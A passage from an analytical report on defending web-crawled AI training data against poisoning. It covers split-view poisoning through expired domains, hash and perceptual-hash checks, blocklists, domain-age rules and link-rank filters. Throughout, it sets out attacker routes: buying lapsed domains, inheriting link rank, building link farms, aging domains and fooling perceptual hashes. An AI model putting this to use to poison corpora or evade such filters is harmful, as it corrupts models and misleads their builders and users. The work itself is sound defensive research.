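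The second test targeted the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to recognise sexual content. The team chose ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe. The main text gives a success rate above 90%, but the appendix gives 90%, or nine of the ten pictures.

Each target required replacing 0.00025% of the dataset, about a fortieth of what $60 would buy. All 20 targets were in the same training run, so the replaced images totaled about 20,000, or 0.005% of the dataset. The success rates are rough because the team trained only one model, and with six successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 88%. Even a 26% chance of success would be worth $1,000 to a determined attacker. An attacker would also have to wait for someone to download the images and train on them, which the team assumed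 would happen.

### Comparing fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint. SHA-256, the function that Carlini and colleagues recommend, produces 256 bits. The check works as follows:

1. When the dataset's maker collects an image x, the maker computes its fingerprint h = H(x), where H is the hash function.
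2. The maker publishes h in the list, next to the image's URL and caption.
3. Later, a user's program fetches whatever the URL now serves, x′, and computes H(x′).
4. If H(x′) = h, the program keeps the image. Otherwise it discards it.

An attacker who buys the domain can then make images disappear from the user's copy, but he can't insert his own. To do so he would need a poisoned image with the same fingerprint as the original, and there is no known practical way to make one for SHA-256. The user must still get the list from an honest source, because anyone who can edit the list can edit the fingerprints too. Public logs of a dataset's contents could expose such tampering.

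*Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and warns that attackers may be able to get around the older MD5 hash function. This weakness matters less when the attacker buys an expired domain. The practical attacks on MD5 let someone create two files with the same hash, but this attacker didn't create the original image and has to match its existing hash, which is still impractical. The weakness would help someone who owned the site from the start, since they could prepare a harmless image and a poisoned one with the same hash and swap them after the dataset's release.

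### What the check discards

The drawback is that websites change their images all the time. They resize them, compress them again or add a watermark, and any of these changes the fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions by comparing images downloaded in 2018 with what the same URLs served in 2023. Of 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. The check would therefore discard

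(2.9 − 1.1) / 2.9 = 62%

of the images that a user could still download. The study also describes the loss as about 55% of the dataset, which divides the same 1.8 million images by the original 3.3 million, and as a threefold reduction, from 3.3 million to 1.1 million. The threefold figure includes 400,000 images that were already offline and would have been missing anyway, so 62% is the best measure of what the check itself costs.

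Almost all of those 1.8 million rejections were false positives for security purposes, since the search for attacks on this dataset found only a squatter's advertisements. But some of the rejected images were useless for other reasons. In the first version of the study, the team trained a face recogniser on images from two face datasets that still matched their hashes, then ran it on those that didn't. It correctly identified 88.2% of the changed FaceScrub images but only 46.8% of the changed PubFig images. Some PubFig sites had put up placeholders, and others had resized the picture so that the coordinates in the dataset no longer pointed to the face. A hash check on PubFig would have removed many unusable images as well as usable ones.

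A user who downloads soon after release should lose fewer images, but how many fewer is hard to say. If Conceptual Captions had changed at a steady rate, about 18% of the surviving images would have stopped matching each year. For LAION-400M, however, the team used a looser test, based on CLIP's internal description of each image, and found that 175 million images had changed after five months and 183 million after nine. Websites are unlikely to have changed so many images in five months and then almost stopped, so the way the team or LAION processed the downloads may explain part of the difference.

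A narrower rule would discard changed images only from domains that had also changed owner. The team's search for attacks used both criteria and flagged at most three domains in Conceptual Captions, so a builder who followed this rule would keep nearly all of the 1.8 million images. The rule would depend on detecting every change of owner, which is harder than comparing fingerprints.

### Perceptual hashes

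A perceptual hash is meant to survive ordinary editing. One common method shrinks the picture, reduces it to a coarse pattern of light and dark, and records that pattern in a few dozen bits. A resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same bits, so the user can accept any image whose hash is close enough to the original's. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. On Conceptual Captions, a perceptual check would recover many of the images that SHA-256 rejects.

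An attacker can also exploit the tolerance that saves these images. Researchers have shown how to adjust a picture until its perceptual hash matches that of a completely different one. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that a perceptual hash would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning. It would stop a careless attacker who uploads a new picture, and it identified the squatter's advertisements as changes. But the software for computing the hash is public, so an attacker can test his images against it before uploading them.

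The training test used unmodified pictures, so it is unknown how well the poison would work after those adjustments. The team listed near-duplicate checks as future work. For now, a perceptual hash can reduce accidental damage to a dataset, but a builder shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who knows about it.

### Which datasets have hashes, and who checks them

Before the study, only two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes of the images, and most people ignored them. Neither dataset had an official download program. For each dataset, the team looked at the six most popular unofficial programs and found only one that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub program checked them by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate script.

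According to the 2024 version of the study, six of the lists began to include SHA-256 hashes of the images after the team contacted the makers of all ten datasets: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION lists. The three datasets added in the revision had no hashes, even though their makers published these datasets after the study had appeared.

CommonPool is the largest list with hashes, covering 12.8 billion captioned images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes its release as a table of URLs, text and other data, including a hash of each image, with a script that downloads the images from the web. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, describes the SHA-256 hashes as a safeguard against data poisoning.

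As *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out, everyone who wants the images has to scrape them from the web, so each download is another opportunity for split-view poisoning unless the user's program compares the hashes.

Carlini and colleagues added an option to img2dataset that verifies SHA-256 hashes, but in version 1.47.0 it is off by default. The program computes a SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads and saves it with the results. The saved hash records what the user received, for later comparison, but doesn't show whether the image matches the original. The documentation on PyPI suggests verification for people who want to be "extra safe", and warns that some rejected images are still good.

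The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. They also reported that LAION-400M's makers had kept the hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". That preference is understandable given a possible loss of 62%.

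### Text corpora and Common Crawl's digests

Most text corpora avoid split-view poisoning because they contain the text itself. Someone who downloads FineWeb today doesn't contact the original websites, so buying one of those sites' domains now can't change the text they receive. A text dataset that consists only of URLs has the same weakness as LAION. A mixed dataset such as MMC4 includes its text but links to its images, so the images can still be replaced.

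Common Crawl also stores a fingerprint, or payload digest, with each page it collects. The digest uses SHA-1, an older hash function than SHA-256, and covers the content that the website sent. Users can recompute it to check whether a page was damaged in storage or during download. Equal digests in two snapshots also show that a page didn't change between crawls, but different digests are weak evidence of a meaningful change, because many pages include a date or an advertisement that changes on every visit. The digest offers limited protection against tampering with the archive, since anyone able to replace a stored page could also replace its digest.

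A hash check stops an attacker who takes over a domain after its content was collected, but it can't detect content that was already poisoned at that point. If an attacker registers a new domain and publishes 250 poison documents, Common Crawl will compute a correct digest for each one it collects, and the documents will pass every later check. The same applies to an image that was already poisoned when a dataset's maker computed its SHA-256 hash.

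In the first version of their study, Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who buys an expired domain before the next crawl could also link from it to new domains of his own, which would help the crawler find them. For ethical reasons, they didn't try this, but they did search ten years of Common Crawl's index for suitable domains, at a cost of $0.84 in computing fees.

The team noticed that the crawler seemed to give lower priority to domains that had failed in several consecutive crawls. That would favour recently lapsed domains, but the evidence is weak because the team's own domains were deliberately returning errors.

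The attacker's share of the text can also grow as builders filter the crawl. One megabyte was about 2.5 billionths of the autumn 2022 snapshot. CC-100 is a multilingual corpus made by filtering Common Crawl. If the same megabyte got through its filters, it would be about 0.001% of the English text and 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language with tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Ethiopia.

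## What security measurements show about new and re-registered domains

Security researchers have tracked new and re-registered domains for more than a decade, mainly to protect people from phishing (fake pages that steal passwords), malware and spam. Their measurements are the best evidence of how often bad actors use such domains and how quickly anyone notices. But the researchers did not label poison documents, so a corpus builder has to judge how much of the evidence applies.

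### How many new domains are malicious

Published figures for the share of new domains that are bad range from about 1% to over 70%, mainly because researchers count different things as bad. The highest figure comes from *Newly Registered Domains* (2019) by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 looked up new domains in the company's own web filter, which classed over 70% of them as malicious, suspicious or not safe for work.

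The suspicious class includes parked domains, which show only a placeholder, and pages with too little content to judge. Gambling sites count as not safe for work. The filter put only 1.27% of the new domains in the malicious class, which covers malware, phishing and servers that control infected computers. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, the malicious share was 0.07%, so a new domain was about 18 times as likely to be malicious.

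Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN got a similar result with different labels in *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*. They compared 16.6 million names registered under generic top-level domains in the first quarter of 2025 with several security blocklists through the end of May. About 1.5 million names (9%) appeared on at least one list, mostly for spam. The published percentages imply that about 240,000 were listed for phishing and fewer than 5,000 for malware or for controlling infected computers. Excluding spam, about 1.5% of the names were listed.

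Infoblox, which sells domain security, reported in 2026 that it had rated nearly 25% of 120 million newly observed domains as high or critical risk. Such a rating doesn't mean that anyone saw the domain do harm.

All of these figures describe registrations, and many malicious domains disappear before a monthly crawler could reach them. In *DarkDNS*, Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024) monitored the public logs of security certificates, which websites need for encrypted connections, to detect new domains within hours. They found 6.8 million new domains between November 2023 and January 2024. About 1% never appeared in the daily lists of registered names, apparently because they lasted less than a day. Over half of the confirmed cases were gone within six hours. Two large registrars told the team that they usually delete such domains for abuse, account suspensions or credit card fraud. Malicious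 domains therefore probably make up a smaller share of the new domains in a crawl than of new registrations.

### What blocklists miss, and for how long

Sommese and colleagues also checked ten blocklists every day until the end of April 2024. One of the ten was the Toulouse collection, which several corpus builders use, and the team took three lists from it. The team found 555,491 new domains that were deleted before February 2024 but lasted long enough to appear in a daily list of domains. At least one blocklist flagged 37,188 of these, or about 7%. The blocklists flagged 5% of the 42,358 confirmed domains that lasted less than a day and, in 94% of those cases, did so only after the domain was gone.

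If most early deletions are for abuse, the ten lists together missed more than nine in ten abusive domains. But the registrars gave no exact numbers, so the true miss rate is uncertain.

Adding more lists helps because they overlap so little. In June 2025, Plonka, Palacio and Perouli compared three free threat lists, including the Toulouse malware list, for *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025). The Toulouse list shared 55,451 names with one of the others, but only 665 names were on all three. They then tested the lists on a week of traffic from a research and education network. Users looked up 1.79 million distinct names, of which the lists matched 27, 236 and 2,907, and no name matched all three. The lists also rarely include the reason a name was added. One maintainer kept blocking a popular domain that the maintainer of another list deliberately left unblocked, so a corpus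 builder who merged the two lists would block it.

The largest study of delay in blocklisting, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), covers 690,502 phishing domains that appeared on blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024. It separates domains that attackers registered themselves from legitimate sites that they broke into. The median time from registration to first listing was 16.3 days for the attackers' own domains and 86 days for the legitimate sites. The averages were much longer, at 206 and 332 days.

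These delays include any time when the domain was harmless, so they overstate how long the lists take to flag abuse. The division between the groups is also rough. The team put a domain in the first group if its name contained or imitated a brand or looked random, or if it was part of a bulk purchase. A phishing domain with an innocent-looking name would have ended up in the second group.

The delay varied widely by target. The median was 1.4 days for domains that imitated the US Postal Service, 1.3 days for those that imitated the Russian retailer Ozon, and 440 days for those that imitated Microsoft. Lim and colleagues suggest that more active monitoring or simpler attacks may explain the fast cases. The delay also varied by list. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, usually listed a domain first. Four other lists followed with median delays of 2.3 to 4.4 days, while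 two more took 64 and 931 days.

Applying a recent blocklist to an older crawl avoids most of these delays. But researchers can measure delays only for domains that were eventually listed, and waiting doesn't help catch domains that are never listed.

### Predicting abuse at registration

Some systems try to identify malicious domains before they do any harm. The best-known, PREDATOR, uses only facts available at registration. Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) reasoned that criminals need many domains to make money and to replace the ones they lose, so they would register names in bursts and the names would resemble each other. On five months of .com and .net registrations, PREDATOR detected 70% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.35% of legitimate ones.

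Those are good rates for detecting phishing and spam. If 1.5% of a million new domains were malicious, PREDATOR would flag 10,500 of those 15,000 and about 3,450 legitimate ones, so about three out of four flagged domains would be malicious.

Several registries have since built predictors of their own. The DNS Abuse Institute (2023) listed systems in use at the registries for .nl, .eu and .uk, but gave no error rates. A corpus builder couldn't easily copy them, because registries have data that outsiders don't. Robberechts (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Identify Domain Abuse at Time of Registration*, described signals such as fake contact details and the reuse of a name, address or phone number from an earlier malicious registration. Most of this contact information is now hidden from the public.

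Cheadle and colleagues designed a method that uses only the public fields. They first group new domains that have the same registrar and the same name servers (the machines that tell browsers where to find a site). Within each group, they look for runs of registrations no more than five seconds apart. They then keep batches of 10 to 1,000 domains whose names share a feature, such as a repeated word. When a registrar compared a sample with its customer accounts, every batch of at least 10 domains belonged to a single customer.

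About 16% of all the new domains were in such batches, compared with 24% of the phishing domains and 46% of the spam domains, so being in a batch is weak evidence of phishing. Companies also buy domains in batches for advertising networks or to protect a brand. At some registrars, more than half of the new domains were in batches, but the abuse rate was below 1%.

The batches are more useful once one domain in them is known to be malicious. By treating the rest of its batch as suspect, the team flagged 266,000 domains that no blocklist had caught and could have flagged another 23,000 earlier than the lists did. This might help against an attacker who buys 22 domains in one order, as in the earlier example of a check that catches 90% of domains. But someone would first have to identify one of the 22 as malicious, and the attacker could avoid creating a batch by spreading the purchases over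 a day.

Registration-time systems also miss attacks from old domains. Unit 42 acknowledges that its detector for new registrations does not catch attacks from domains that criminals have left to age or have broken into.

### Who takes over expired domains

The most recent large study of re-registration is *Echoes of the Past*, which Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues presented at the MADWeb security workshop in February 2026. They used a commercial feed of registration records from 11 July to 12 August 2025. They counted a domain as re-registered if it appeared as newly registered but an older record showed an earlier creation date. They found 1.5 million re-registrations, or about 46,600 a day.

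The study counts 144.6 million new registrations in the same period, which would make re-registrations only 1% of the total. That total is hard to believe, since the ICANN researchers counted 16.6 million new generic names in a whole quarter. The feed may include updates to existing registrations. A better comparison is Verisign's count of 11.5 million new .com and .net registrations in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, Verisign would process about 4.1 million registrations in 32 days, and the 781,709 re-registered .com and .net names in the study equal about a fifth of that. This estimate is rough because the periods differ, but re-registration is clearly common.

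The team then focused on the 66,000 re-registered domains that Infoblox's business customers had looked up. Infoblox already had records on 43,100 of them, and 5,330 of those were malicious. For the other 22,900, the researchers collected each site's code and a screenshot where they could. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how threatening each site looked, and a second program combined this rating with other features to classify the site. The researchers trained this second program on 2,000 sites that a security professional had labelled by hand. In testing, 95% of the sites it classified as malicious were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious sites.

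It flagged 3,841 of the 22,900 domains, which brought the total to 9,171, or 13.9% of the domains that customers had looked up. Of the newly flagged sites, 3,039 were gambling sites, 312 were adult sites and 308 were scams. Without gambling, the malicious share of the 22,900 falls from 17% to 3.5%. The study does not classify the more than 1.4 million re-registered domains that Infoblox's customers never visited.

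Some re-registered domains are now used for something unrelated to their original purpose. The domain squirrel-run.com belonged to a local golf club for nearly two decades and now offers a slot-machine app in Indonesian. The former site of the IEEE's ICDL, an academic conference, also hosts gambling. The domain netdna-ssl.com used to deliver images and scripts for many websites. After it expired, Infoblox's business customers still sent requests to thousands of hosts under it, probably because old web pages pointed there.

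Muzammil and colleagues also summarize earlier research. Lever and colleagues (2016) found 27,000 re-registered domains on public blocklists over six years. Lauinger and colleagues showed in 2016 that buyers often register deleted names almost immediately, sometimes in under a second, and in 2017 studied how registrars compete for the valuable ones. In 2022, So and colleagues bought 201 expired domains and found that the domains still received substantial traffic. A 2014 study of websites that US banks had abandoned after closures and mergers found that malicious actors had acquired 33% of the expired domains.

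So most buyers seem to want the visitors or search ranking that a domain's previous owner built up. An attacker who wants to poison a corpus would compete with them for the best domains, but he needs only one or two. He could choose a domain with a few good links and almost no visitors, which would be less attractive to a casino.

### What registration records still reveal

Registration records used to name a domain's owner. Since the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, registries and registrars have hidden most personal details, for legitimate owners and attackers alike. A corpus builder can usually still see the creation and expiry dates, registrar, name servers and some status codes.

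For decades, people looked up these records through WHOIS, whose results are inconsistent and hard for software to read. Its successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), dates from 2015 and returns the same kind of information in a standard format, which makes lookups easier to automate but doesn't restore the owner's name.

Looking up every domain in a crawl is slow but possible. Sommese and colleagues made about 76,000 RDAP queries a day and kept to one domain per second to avoid overloading the registries. Ostendorff analysed 5.6 million hosts in one snapshot. Looking up that many domains at the same rate would take about 74 days, though fewer lookups would be needed because many hosts share a registered domain. One registry operator, CentralNic, allows 7,200 queries an hour, which would cut the time to about a month. The builder could reuse most of the answers for the next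 snapshot, but would have to repeat lookups to detect re-registrations.

Some lookups fail. Sommese and colleagues got no answer for about 3% of new domains, and for 34% of those that seemed to have lasted less than a day. Lim and colleagues obtained creation dates from WHOIS and RDAP for only 62.4% of their phishing domains. Adding archived lists of registered names, certificate logs and records of past internet traffic raised this to 76.3%. Many phishing domains are short-lived, so an ordinary crawl would probably have fewer gaps.

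It is harder to check a domain's registration at a past date, because an RDAP lookup returns the current record. If a page was crawled in 2024 but its domain's creation date is in 2025, someone must have re-registered the domain after the crawl, and the record doesn't show who owned it when the page was collected. If nobody has re-registered an expired domain, there may be no record at all.

Zone files avoid some of these problems. A zone file lists the active domains under one top-level domain, and ICANN runs a service that shares daily copies with approved users. A builder who has kept the copies can see when each domain first appeared and whether it ever disappeared, without sending RDAP queries. But most country-code domains don't take part, so the method doesn't work for much of the non-English web. The alternative is to buy historical records from a commercial supplier.

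### Signs that a domain has changed hands

Because the owner's name is hidden, a builder has to infer a change of ownership from other signs. Four are practical to check, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | After deletion and re-registration | After an auction sale | Legitimate events that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creation date is later than in an older record | Yes | No, because the original registration continues | The former owner missed the deadline and registered the name again |
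| The domain disappears from the zone file for days or weeks | Yes | Often not | An unpaid bill, a suspension that the registrar later lifts, or a technical mistake |
| The name servers change | Usually | Usually | A move to another web host or DNS provider |
| The text changes completely between snapshots | If the new owner replaces the site | If the new owner replaces the site | A redesign, a merger, or a different business under the same owner |

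A reset creation date is the clearest of these signs. Muzammil and colleagues treated it as proof of a new owner, on the reasonable assumption that few people let a domain go through weeks of grace periods and then buy it back. They couldn't verify this because the records are redacted. But the creation date doesn't reveal a new owner when a domain is sold at auction.

Checking for gaps in the zone file finds the same deleted domains, but gaps can arise harmlessly in more ways, such as the temporary lapses that caused two of Carlini and colleagues' false alarms.

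Name servers change after most auction sales, but many website owners also change them for ordinary reasons. Sommese and colleagues found that 2.5% of new domains changed name servers within their first day. The choice of provider is also a weak signal, because half of the domains that lasted less than a day used Cloudflare, which also serves many legitimate sites.

Text is the only one of these signs that a builder can check with Common Crawl alone. Looking for exact matches would not work, because web content changes constantly. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a daily crawl of tens of thousands of domains in which only 3% of script addresses always returned the same content. A builder should instead look for a new language or subject, which would easily catch a golf club's website that became an Indonesian casino site.

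It would not catch an attacker who restores the golf club's old pages from a web archive and adds 250 new ones. Gambling operators have no reason to restore the old pages, since they want visitors to gamble, but an attacker who only wants a crawler to read the new pages can leave the rest of the site as it was.

Combining the signs would reduce the errors. A domain with new name servers and a new subject is more suspicious than one with only new name servers. The builder could also remove only the text collected after the change, since earlier snapshots came from the previous owner. In the golf club's case, this would remove the slot machine pages and keep the club's own. If a business had been sold to an honest buyer, the corpus would lose only the new pages.

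### How far the results apply to poison

Like the Toulouse list, security blocklists depend on someone noticing harm, and a page of false statements about a software command doesn't harm its visitors. Even real phishing can stay unlisted for more than a year, as the slow detection of domains imitating Microsoft shows. A security blocklist will therefore probably miss a poisoned page that does no visible harm.

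PREDATOR's 70% detection rate probably won't hold for poisoned domains either. The system detects people who register many similar names in bursts, but a poisoner can put all 250 documents on one domain with an ordinary name. Some other detectors look for cheap, tolerant hosts. *MANTIS* (2025), for example, describes one that finds malicious domains through hosting infrastructure with a poor reputation. A poisoner doesn't need such hosts, because a reputable one would have little reason to turn away a customer who publishes unremarkable articles about software.

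Timing slightly favours the defender. Sommese and colleagues cite a study in which the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to the last victim. A poisoner's site has to stay online until the crawler arrives, which could take weeks, and model builders can wait months before they filter the crawl. The extra time helps only if someone is looking for poison, and the people who compile phishing lists are not.

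The findings about domains themselves should hold for any attacker. Domain names are cheap, their owners are hidden, and re-registration is too common to be treated as an attack in itself. Screening re-registered domains also has a benefit unrelated to poisoning, because many of them contain gambling spam, which most corpus builders would be glad to remove anyway.

### A minimum age for domains

The simplest rule based on this research is to reject pages from young domains. Unit 42 recommends that companies block any domain for 32 days after registration or a change of ownership, according to Help Net Security's *Should you block newly registered domains?*. The researchers acknowledged that this might seem "a bit aggressive" because of false positives, but considered the threats worse. In a training corpus, a false positive would mean missing text, rather than a site that an office worker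 can't open for a month.

In a corpus, the rule would reject a page if

crawl date − creation date < A,

where A is the minimum age. Research on malicious domains makes this look very effective. Of the domains that *MANTIS* predicted to be malicious, 75.8% had been registered in the previous month and 96.1% in the previous year. But those attackers had little reason to wait, and a published age rule would give them one.

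Waiting to meet a minimum domain age A adds little to an attacker's costs. If A is 32 days, he registers the domain a month earlier at no extra cost, because the registration fee already covers a year. If A is one year, he needs a single renewal, which brings the total to $22.34 for one domain, or about $491 for 22, at the wholesale price of $11.17 a year. He could also skip the wait by buying an older domain at auction.

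Some attackers already let domains age. TechRadar's *There are more malicious domains online than ever before* reports that Unit 42 began studying dormant domains after learning that the SolarWinds hackers had used them. Unit 42 built a detector for domains that seemed deliberately aged, and classed 3.8% of the domains it found as malicious and another 19% as suspicious. The malicious share is three times the 1.27% it found among new domains.

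A minimum domain age of one year still has some value, because it stops an attacker from using a new domain to exploit a recent event or to reach a model whose training data will be collected next month. The attacker would have to plan ahead, buy an auctioned name or post on someone else's site.

Nobody seems to have measured how much legitimate text an age rule would remove. A 32-day minimum would probably remove little if the corpus combines many snapshots. The rule would exclude a new site from its first crawl or two, but later crawls would collect the same pages if they were still online. Many legitimate sites also start slowly. In *MANTIS*, benign domains first appeared in internet traffic an average of 10 days after registration, compared with two days for malicious ones.

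A one-year minimum would do more damage. Some sites exist for only a year, such as those for a conference, an election campaign or a disaster appeal. If the owner doesn't renew the domain, as happens with about a quarter of the .com and .net names due for renewal, its pages never become old enough to enter the corpus. A corpus meant to teach a model about recent events would also miss the websites of new companies and software projects, which are often the best sources about them.

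A softer rule would limit how many pages each young domain can contribute. With a limit of 50 pages, most small sites would lose nothing, but an attacker would need five domains to place 250 documents. Five domains cost $56 at wholesale prices, so the limit would contain careless spammers better than it would stop a determined attacker.

### When almost every flagged page is innocent

Even an accurate check will remove mostly legitimate pages if poison is rare. As an illustration, imagine a crawl of 1,000,000 pages, 250 of them poisoned, and a check that catches 90% of poison documents but wrongly flags 5% of legitimate pages. It removes 225 poison documents and about 50,000 legitimate pages. In general, the share of removed pages that are poisoned is

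tp / (tp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the poisoned share of the crawl, t is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Here the result is 0.45%, or about one removed page in 223.

The poisoned share in this example is also unrealistically high. The next table repeats the calculation with the same 250 poison documents in a full snapshot of 2.5 billion pages. It also applies PREDATOR's error rates, on the generous assumption that they would hold for poison and for individual pages. All the rows are illustrative.

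| Pages in the crawl | Detection rate | False positive rate | Poison documents removed | Legitimate pages removed | Legitimate pages lost per poison document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 5% | 225 | 50,000 | 222 |
| 1 million | 70% | 0.35% | 175 | 3,500 | 20 |
| 2.5 billion | 90% | 5% | 225 | 125 million | 556,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 70% | 0.35% | 175 | 8.75 million | 50,000 |

A check that detects 90% of poisoned pages could wrongly flag only about one legitimate page in 11 million if half of the pages it removed from the full snapshot were to be poisoned. None of the systems in these studies has a false positive rate nearly that low.

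The 5% of legitimate pages lost to an age rule would come from the newest sites. Losing 5% at random might be acceptable, because it would hardly affect a model and corpus builders already discard most of what they crawl.

A builder could also use the check to select pages for closer inspection instead of deleting them. Having a language model read 50,000 flagged pages would be affordable, and the builder could then return most of the legitimate ones to the corpus. Inspection would work for crude poison such as random text after a trigger, but less well for the plain changelogs that Hu and colleagues used, which look much like the legitimate pages around them.

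The 25 poison documents that survive in the example are fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so the check would probably have stopped that attack. This holds only if the check judges each page separately. If the attacker had put all 250 documents on one domain and the builder had used a domain rule, either all of them or none would have survived.

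## Selecting sites by links, popularity or credibility

Links to a domain should be harder to fake than its registration and hosting details, because they come from other people rather than the domain's owner. Search engines have relied on links since the late 1990s, and Common Crawl already uses them to rank hosts when it decides what to fetch. A corpus builder could use these published ranks to drop every host below some threshold.

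### Harmonic centrality and PageRank

Common Crawl publishes two scores for each host, both computed from a graph of which hosts link to which. The first is harmonic centrality:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

The sum runs over every other host u, and d(u, v) is the smallest number of link steps from u to v. A host one step away adds 1, a host two steps away adds 1/2, and a host with no path to v adds nothing. The standard definition counts paths leading to v. If it counted paths leading out, an attacker could raise a host's score just by linking to Wikipedia. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) reverses the direction, describing the measure as how easily a domain can reach others.

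The second score, PageRank, comes from an imaginary random walk. As *The Power of Local Information in PageRank* (2016) sets it out, the walker starts at a random page. At each page he stops with probability 1 − α and otherwise follows a random link, or jumps to a random page if there are no links. A page's score is the chance that the walk ends there. For hosts that all have at least one outgoing link, this gives

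P(v) = (1 − α)/N + α Σ P(u)/L(u),

where N is the number of hosts, the sum runs over the hosts u that link to v, and L(u) is the number of hosts that u links to. The usual value of α is 0.85.

A small example web has five hosts: an encyclopedia, a newspaper, a gardening club, a personal blog and a new domain. The encyclopedia and the newspaper link to each other. The newspaper also links to the gardening club, which links to the encyclopedia. The blog links to the newspaper, and the new domain links to the encyclopedia.

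| Host | Linked from | Harmonic centrality | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Newspaper, club, fresh domain | 3.50 | 0.376 |
| Newspaper | Encyclopedia, blog | 3.00 | 0.375 |
| Gardening club | Newspaper | 2.33 | 0.189 |
| Personal blog | Nobody | 0 | 0.030 |
| Fresh domain | Nobody | 0 | 0.030 |

The club's score of 2.33 is the sum of 1 for the newspaper, 1/2 each for the encyclopedia and the blog, and 1/3 for the fresh domain. The fresh domain gets the lowest possible score on both measures, and its link to the encyclopedia doesn't raise either score. But the blog gets the same scores, so no threshold can reject the fresh domain and keep the blog.

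Hosts with no inbound links rarely get into a crawl. Fewer than 0.3% of the hosts in Ostendorff's 2024 sample were missing from the link graph. A filter that rejected only unlinked hosts would therefore remove almost nothing. To be useful, the threshold has to be high enough to reject hosts with one or two weak links, which is all that many small legitimate sites have.

Common Crawl has used harmonic centrality to set crawl priorities since 2017, according to Search Engine Journal. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, wrote in the mailing-list thread *page level webgraph? and opening BVgraph files* (Patel, 2020) that the most important use of the ranks is to set how many pages and subdomains the crawler may fetch from each domain. A poorly linked domain therefore gets a small allowance, so an attacker may need several domains.

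### What an expired domain inherits

Inbound links sit on other people's pages, so they remain when a domain changes owner. Suppose the gardening club lets its domain lapse and an attacker registers it. The newspaper's link still points there, so his site starts with a harmonic centrality of 2.33 instead of 0. It keeps that score, whatever he publishes, until someone at the newspaper removes the link.

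He can also pass the score on to other domains. If he adds one link from the club's old site to his fresh domain, the fresh domain's harmonic centrality rises from 0 to 2.17, nearly as high as the club's, and its PageRank rises from 0.030 to 0.105. PageRank is shared among all the hosts that a site links to, but harmonic centrality isn't, so a single expired domain could raise the harmonic centrality of any number of fresh ones.

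Nobody seems to have measured how long an expired domain keeps its rank, but indirect evidence suggests it does so for months. Ostendorff compared host ranks in graphs up to about 15 months apart and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. His main graph combined crawls from September 2023 to February 2024. A domain that spent five weeks offline between owners could easily have kept its inbound links in such a graph.

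Individual links change much faster. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built graphs of links between domains for each of three months in late 2024, and only 19% of the 2.2 billion distinct links appeared in all three. Some of this change occurs because the crawler fetches different pages each month. A maintained site can keep its rank by attracting new links as old ones disappear, but an abandoned site probably can't, so its rank should fall faster than average.

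In March 2026, the statistics site described in Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) gained a tool that shows any domain's harmonic centrality and PageRank over time. The tool is useful to researchers, but it is equally useful to a buyer checking which lapsed domains still rank well.

A corpus builder could reduce the problem by ignoring links older than the domain's current registration. A name that was deleted and re-registered would then lose its inherited rank, but the builder would have to look up creation dates and keep old link graphs. The method wouldn't work on a name sold at auction.

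### Link farms, trusted seeds and popularity lists

An attacker can also create links with a link farm, a group of sites that exist only to link to another site. PageRank is vulnerable to link farms because every host gets a minimum score that it can pass on. If k hosts with no inbound links each link only to the attacker's new domain, they multiply its PageRank by 1 + 0.85k, so a hundred hosts would multiply it by 86. Hosts under a single registered domain cost nothing extra, while a hundred separate domains would cost about $1,117 at wholesale prices. The crawler must fetch the farm's pages before their links count, so the farm first needs a link from another site.

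Harmonic centrality resists this attack much better, because each host in the farm adds only 1 to the score. Suppose that 50 million domains can each reach a newspaper's site in four steps. A link from the newspaper to the attacker's site would put all of them five steps away and add 50 million ÷ 5, or 10 million, to its score. Burns similarly advises website owners that one link from a site deep in the web's core could do more than dozens from isolated sites. An attacker facing Common Crawl's ranking would do better to buy one well-linked expired domain than to build a farm.

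Burns also describes search-engine consultants who use harmonic centrality to choose where to seek links, because they expect that more crawling will make AI systems more familiar with their clients. He reports no measured case of manipulation, but consultants now have a commercial reason to attempt it.

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed TrustRank as a way to defeat link farms. It works like PageRank, except that random jumps go only to a small set of seed sites that a person has checked. A farm that can't be reached by links from a seed scores zero, however many hosts it has. In the paper's tests, fewer than 200 seeds were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web.

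In the five-host example, with the encyclopedia as the only seed, the fresh domain and the blog both score zero and the gardening club scores 0.163. TrustRank therefore removes the benefit of a link farm, but the club's domain keeps its score under whoever now owns it. TrustRank also gives the blog a lower score than PageRank does. The builder would also have to keep checking the seeds, because an expired seed would be the most valuable domain for an attacker to buy.

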